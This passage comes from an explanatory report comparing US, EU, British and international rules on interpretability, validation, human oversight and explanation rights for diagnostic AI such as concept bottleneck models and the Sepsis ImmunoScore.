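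A significant change to a device can require a new submission to the FDA. A developer can avoid this for certain changes by including a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without another submission.

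For a concept bottleneck model, such a plan might let the developer recalibrate the "infection" concept at each hospital if the developer then retests the label predictor. If the plan covered adding Hoffmann and colleagues' module, which adjusts related concepts after a correction, it should also require a test of the corrected predictions.

### An authorised product that displays its indicators

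The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, was the first AI sepsis tool the FDA authorised. It assesses patients whose doctor suspects sepsis and has already ordered a blood culture. It uses up to 22 measurements and other facts, such as age, to compute a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of having or developing sepsis within 24 hours. It then places the patient in one of four risk categories.

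Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision, which includes a sample screen for a patient with a score of 92. The screen lists the measurements that raised her risk, including a systolic blood pressure of 77 mmHg and a temperature of 39.9 °C, separately from those that lowered it, such as a normal creatinine. Each measurement has a value and a collection time, so a doctor can spot an old result. The screen also shows that albumin was unavailable.

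The product requires twelve inputs, including blood pressure and creatinine, and gives no score if any of them is still missing after three and a half hours. It estimates missing values for the other ten inputs, which include lactate.

This display resembles the output of a concept bottleneck model, but the explanation is post-hoc. The score comes from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and the list of factors is based on SHAP values. The program estimates these values with 100 rounds of random simulation. It always uses the same starting point for the random numbers, so the same patient gets the same explanation each time, although a different starting point might give slightly different values. A doctor also has no estimate of "circulatory failure" or "infection" to dispute or correct.

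Some displayed contributions can look odd. For example, the sample patient's white blood cell count of 11.5 is slightly above the usual range but is listed among the factors that lowered her risk. The summary includes a warning that the relationship between inputs and risk can be complex. That may be true, but it gives the doctor no way to tell a real interaction between measurements from a fault in the model.

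The main study included 746 patients at three hospitals, 698 of whom appear in the results. Three physicians reviewed each patient's record without seeing the score. When their majority opinion decided who had sepsis, the AUC was 0.81, above the target of 0.75.

| Risk category | Score | Patients | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 12.2 | 232 | 7 (3%) |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 (13%) |
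| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 (37%) |
| Very high | Above 87.2 | 33 | 23 (70%) |

The two highest categories together contained 124 of the 151 patients with sepsis, or 82%. For 99 of those 151 patients, sepsis had begun before the result was available, so the study tested diagnosis more than early warning. The score is not a probability, and the FDA's summary warns against reading a score of 20 as a 20% risk. A score of 80, for example, falls in the "high" category, where 37% of patients had sepsis.

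Tables in the summary show that two of the three hospitals had supplied 180 patients for tuning the model, although the summary describes all three as independent of the hospitals used for training and tuning. Only Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with 356 of the 698 patients, had no part in the model's development. The result is therefore weaker evidence of performance at a new hospital than it first appears.

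### What the authorisation required

Because no similar product was on the market, the FDA created a new category for sepsis prediction software and set rules for it. The order in which the FDA (2024) did this names overreliance on the device as one of the risks. Developers of such software must:

- test it on representative patients who were not in the training data, and report results for each hospital and relevant patient group
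- justify how they decided who had sepsis
- test the effects of measurement errors and missing inputs, and check how the risk score behaves as inputs change
- show that the intended users can operate the software safely and interpret its results correctly
- describe the inputs, the validation results and the situations in which the software may perform poorly
- state that clinicians should not use the result as the only basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis
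- monitor performance after release and tell users how well the software currently works

The order requires information that helps users interpret the output, but it does not require a device to show how much each measurement contributed to a patient's score. Prenosis's list of factors that raise or lower the risk therefore goes beyond the written rules. A black-box sepsis model without such a list could meet the rules if it passed the tests and its users could interpret the score safely.

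The invented sepsis alarm would probably belong to the same category, which allows alarms. Its developer would have to notify the FDA before selling it and show that it was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. The rules do not mention concepts, but it would make sense to include concept corrections in the user tests, because a doctor who misunderstands a correction could make a good prediction worse.

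### Federal rules for health-record software

Separate rules cover predictive tools in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule has required certified software with a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include who developed and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

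These requirements are due to end on 28 December 2026, when ONC's HTI-5 rule takes effect. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025 and published the final rule on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes the duty to provide the 31 facts and the duty to manage risks. ONC kept these cuts even though it scaled back much of its wider plan, abolishing 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34.

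In its proposal, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility for the disclosures, as Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports. Developers had said that most clinical users did not engage with them. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

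Clinicians rarely use the disclosures, but that is weak evidence that the disclosures are worthless. A doctor treating a patient has little reason to look up where a sepsis model's training data came from, but the team deciding whether to buy the model needs to know. Concepts on a screen cannot replace this information. They can help a doctor question one patient's infection estimate, but they don't show whether the developer validated the model only on younger patients.

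Hospitals will now have to get such information in other ways. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their contracts, because many capabilities that certification used to guarantee will depend on what customers negotiate. For a concept bottleneck model, a hospital could ask for the accuracy of each concept, the source of its labels and a description of any side channel, none of which HTI-1 specifically required either.

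FDA requirements still apply to tools that are devices. The independent-review criterion still puts some pressure on developers of exempt tools, such as the invented tiredness model, to disclose information, because the FDA recommends describing the training data and validation results. But the FDA does not review exempt tools before release, so a hospital may be the first to check whether the developer has provided enough information.

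## What do European, British and international rules require?

European Union law has no counterpart to the American exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. It treats software that its maker intends for diagnosing individual patients as a medical device, however clearly the software displays its findings. Most of this software will also count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. From August 2028, the Act will require makers of such medical devices to let users interpret a system's output and override it, but it does not require readable concepts.

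### How diagnostic software becomes high-risk

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes of rising risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage a patient's health or lead to an operation, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Almost all medical device software belongs in class IIa or above, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. For these classes, a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products under EU law, must be involved before the maker can sell the device.

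Needing this outside assessment can make an AI system high-risk under the AI Act. Article 6 sets two conditions for this classification. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party assessment. The list includes the device regulation and the regulation for in vitro diagnostics, which can apply to software that relies mainly on laboratory results.

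The invented sepsis alarm would probably be in class IIb or III, because a missed case can be fatal. The invented tiredness model might not be regulated in the United States, but here it would be in at least class IIa, so it would need a notified body and count as high-risk. Removing the concept predictor would not avoid these rules, because a label predictor that diagnosed arthritis from a radiologist's own findings would still provide diagnostic information. Readable concepts cannot lower the class, because it depends on the harm a wrong decision could do.

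The device regulation already applies in full. It requires makers to manage risks, monitor the device after release and provide clinical evidence, which addresses much the same points as the three IMDRF questions described earlier. Concepts let a maker show where errors arise, but the maker must still show that the final diagnosis is accurate in the intended patients. A black-box model can meet all these requirements because none of them specifies an interpretable design.

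### What users must be able to interpret and override

Two articles of the AI Act are directly relevant to concepts. Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Both articles are binding, unlike the FDA's recommendations on independent review, but neither requires a particular type of model.

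| Duty | What a concept bottleneck model supplies | What the maker must add | Could a black box comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users interpret the output (Article 13) | The findings behind the diagnosis and, with a simple label predictor, their contributions | A definition of each concept and of the final score | Probably, with a well-explained score |
| State accuracy, limits and input requirements (Article 13) | Nothing | Validation results, including for relevant patient groups | Yes |
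| Let overseers understand the system and notice faults (Article 14) | Estimates that a doctor can compare with the chart | Known failures, and warnings about old or missing data | Yes, though some faults are harder to see |
| Help overseers stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Little by itself | Training, warnings and tests with wrong predictions | Yes |
| Let overseers disregard or reverse the output (Article 14) | Concept correction | A way to reject the final diagnosis as well | Yes |

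The first row is the most open to dispute, because "interpret" can mean two things. A doctor may need to know only what a 39% probability of sepsis means and how reliable it is, or she may also need to know why this patient received it. The European Commission's *AI Act* supports the more demanding reading, since it cites the difficulty of finding out why a system made a decision as a reason for the law. But Article 13 requires information that helps explain the output only "where applicable", which suggests that a maker can comply without explaining each prediction. The maker of a black-box sepsis score with four validated risk categories, like those of the Sepsis ImmunoScore, would have a good case that the score complies.

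A concept bottleneck model can also fall short, because a doctor who trusts the name "kidney dysfunction" will misinterpret the output if that concept partly encodes the patient's ward. ShifaMind's instructions would have to make clear that the concepts it displays do not determine the diagnosis codes. The Act doesn't mention leakage or side channels, so a maker would have to test for them on its own initiative.

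The duty on automation bias requires only that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. A maker might try to meet it with a warning and some training, but awareness may not change what doctors do. A reader test that includes some wrong predictions would give better evidence, because the maker could count how often doctors accept them with and without the concepts shown.

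A button that rejects the diagnosis would be enough for overriding. Concept correction goes further, but even an accurate correction can sometimes make the diagnosis worse. A maker that lets users correct concepts should therefore test this feature as part of the device and describe its known problems in the instructions.

Article 26 also requires hospitals to follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The system must record events automatically, but it does not have to record which concepts a doctor checked. A log like the one suggested earlier, with original and corrected values, would exceed the legal minimum.

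### Which dates apply after the Digital Omnibus

In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law is Regulation 2026/1744. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The timetable as of December 2026 is as follows:

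| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Makers and hospitals must support AI literacy among their staff |
| By 1 August 2027 | The Commission publishes guidelines on combining AI Act and device paperwork |
| By 2 August 2027 | The Commission specifies which AI Act duties it will limit where product laws give equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III |
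| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices and other products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus also softened the literacy duty. Makers and hospitals must take measures that suit their staff's knowledge and the setting, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy. A hospital using a concept bottleneck model would be sensible to teach doctors that "infection: 0.3" is an estimate, not a test result. A hospital with a black-box model has the same duty and could teach its staff what the score means and when it tends to fail.

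The new Article 4a also helps with validation. It lets makers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not suffice. A maker could use it to check whether the kidney estimate is less accurate in one ethnic group, if it restricts access to the data and deletes them afterwards. The permission also covers black-box models, but makers can check only the final output of those models.

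If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A black-box sepsis tool from 2027 could therefore stay on the market unaltered for years. Adding Hoffmann and colleagues' module for linked corrections might count as a significant change and bring in the full duties, so the rule could discourage makers from adding better explanations to existing products. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include tools made for some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

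### The reform that could remove these duties

Medical devices may never come directly under Articles 13 and 14. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the two device regulations. According to the European Parliament (2025), the reform is an attempt to reduce the burden on manufacturers. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says it is also meant to solve delays in patients' access to devices.

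The proposal would also move the device regulations from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. For products in Section B, the Act's high-risk duties apply only as far as the EU writes them into the product's own rules. The Omnibus has already moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. According to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into the device rules, while the Council, which represents the member states, wanted both sets of rules to apply in parallel. The Council prevailed, and the industry now regards the device reform as its next chance to change this.

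The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, as the Romanian outlet Calea Europeană reports in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device regulation, and to have the Commission write tailored rules for AI devices. It also wants rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices in healthcare institutions. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council can then begin. The reform is still a proposal, so the 2028 date stands for now.

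The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee's vote that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent checks, and manufacturers have one in avoiding them. For concepts, it matters whether the tailored rules will keep the duties on interpretation and override. The Omnibus permits limits on Articles 9 to 15 only where another law gives equal or better protection, but a move to Section B would remove that safeguard for devices.

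### A right to explanation that misses most medical devices

Articles 13 and 14 protect patients only indirectly, through the clinician. Article 86 gives the affected person a right to have the organisation using an AI system explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, limits this right to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

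The last condition excludes most diagnostic software, which is classed as high-risk under Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not ordinary medical diagnosis. The invented sepsis patient therefore could not use Article 86 to ask why the model gave her a probability of 39%. Annex III does include emergency patient triage, decisions on eligibility for public healthcare services, and the pricing of health insurance. A patient who waited for hours because triage software ranked her as low priority might therefore have a claim under Article 86.

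A concept bottleneck model would give the hospital some of the main elements of the decision, such as a low infection estimate. The hospital would have to add who made the decision, how much weight that person gave the ranking and what else they considered. A hospital using a black-box model could also comply, because the right concerns the decision and the system's part in it, not the system's inner workings. But if a nurse simply followed a black-box ranking, the hospital could explain very little about the decision.

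Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Patients will probably find the right hard to use until those rules apply.

### Automated decisions and case C-203/22

Data-protection law can give patients a stronger right, and it applies today. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions a computer makes alone that significantly affect a person. Decisions based on health data generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. When such decisions are allowed, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act matters only where these GDPR rights don't apply.

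The EU Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. She wanted to know how the assessment worked. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

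The invented sepsis model could easily produce part of such an explanation. If infection had been certain, the patient's probability would have been 84% instead of 39%, and without circulatory failure it would have been 14%. But these figures explain only the label predictor. An opaque network estimated infection from her raw data, so the hospital would also need to explain which measurements the network used and how changing them would affect the estimate. Leakage is a legal problem here as well as a clinical one, because an explanation that mentions only her kidneys does not describe the procedure "actually applied" if the kidney estimate also encodes her ward.

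A black-box model could also comply, because a developer can change its inputs one at a time and report the effect on the output. Choosing realistic changes is difficult, and the oxygen level in Lemaire and colleagues' example was impossible. A hospital should test either kind of model's explanations with patients, because the Court requires that the affected person can understand them. Patients may not understand a list of concepts written for intensive-care doctors.

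Under the ruling, a company also can't refuse to disclose its method solely by claiming that it is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A hospital that buys a model should make sure the contract obliges the vendor to supply what the hospital needs to answer such a request.

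Most diagnoses fall outside these rules because a doctor makes the decision, but a doctor's involvement may not always be enough. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that a doctor who nearly always follows a sepsis score is drawing strongly on it. That argument would be weaker if the hospital's records showed that doctors checked the concepts and sometimes overruled the result. A hospital using a black-box tool could offer similar evidence by recording the diagnoses its doctors rejected. It is unclear whether a court would extend the credit rulings to a medical score that a clinician reviews.

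### Great Britain

The EU AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, which has no general AI law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the rules for diagnostic AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are modelled on older EU directives. Under these regulations, some diagnostic software is class I, so its maker can declare that it complies without an outside assessment. The same product could need assessment by a notified body in the EU. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes.

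The binding duties on device makers in Great Britain concern safety, performance and monitoring. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required makers to collect data on their devices in use and report serious incidents. A concept bottleneck model would let a maker track each finding separately if experts rate a sample of patients. The maker of a black-box model can also comply, by tracking the model's diagnoses and errors.

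The MHRA has treated interpretability as a matter for guidance. Its programme for software and AI devices included Glass Box, a project on how well people can interpret a model and how this affects safety. In September 2025 the agency launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework. The commission's recommendations, planned for 2026, will not bind developers unless the government or the MHRA turns them into rules.

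British data-protection law has also moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data. British courts may take case C-203/22 into account but do not have to follow it. Concepts could help a hospital show that a doctor was meaningfully involved, provided she had the time and authority to disagree. A doctor who reviews the chart and can reject a black-box result may also be meaningfully involved.

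### International principles and WHO guidance

IMDRF, the regulators' forum that set out the three validation questions, published ten principles for good machine learning practice in January 2025. They build on a list that the American, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2021. Developers have no legal duty to follow these recommendations, but they have good reason to, because regulators can draw on them when writing rules or assessing products.

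Several of the principles affect concepts:

- **Reference standards should suit the purpose.** Each concept needs reliable labels as well as the diagnosis. ShifaMind's word-search labels, which no clinician checked, would be hard to defend. A black-box developer needs a sound standard only for the diagnosis.
- **Training and test data should be independent.** A bottleneck offers no advantage here, and its developer has to keep the data for both stages separate from the test patients.
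- **Assessment should focus on the human and the AI working together.** Concept accuracy alone can't show this. A developer would need to test doctors with the displayed concepts and the correction tool, while a black-box developer could test them with the diagnosis alone.
- **Users should receive clear and essential information.** A short list of findings helps, but users also need to know the intended patients, the limits of the model and its performance. A black-box developer can supply all of that.

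The World Health Organization (WHO) puts more emphasis on explanation. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) makes transparency and explainability one of six ethical principles. The WHO recommends that AI be as explainable as possible, with explanations suited to the people receiving them. It also acknowledges that a fully explainable model may be less accurate, so the principle does not rule out black-box models. A concept bottleneck model has a clear advantage under this guidance if it is as accurate as a black-box model, although patients may need a different explanation from their doctors.

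WHO's *Regulatory Considerations on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2023) is closer to what a device regulator would ask for. It recommends documenting the whole development process, validating models on independent data and requiring stronger evidence for riskier tools, with randomised trials as the highest standard. Readable concepts would give a developer more to document and validate, but would not replace any of this evidence. The guidance is mainly for governments, regulators and developers, and is binding only where a country adopts it into law.
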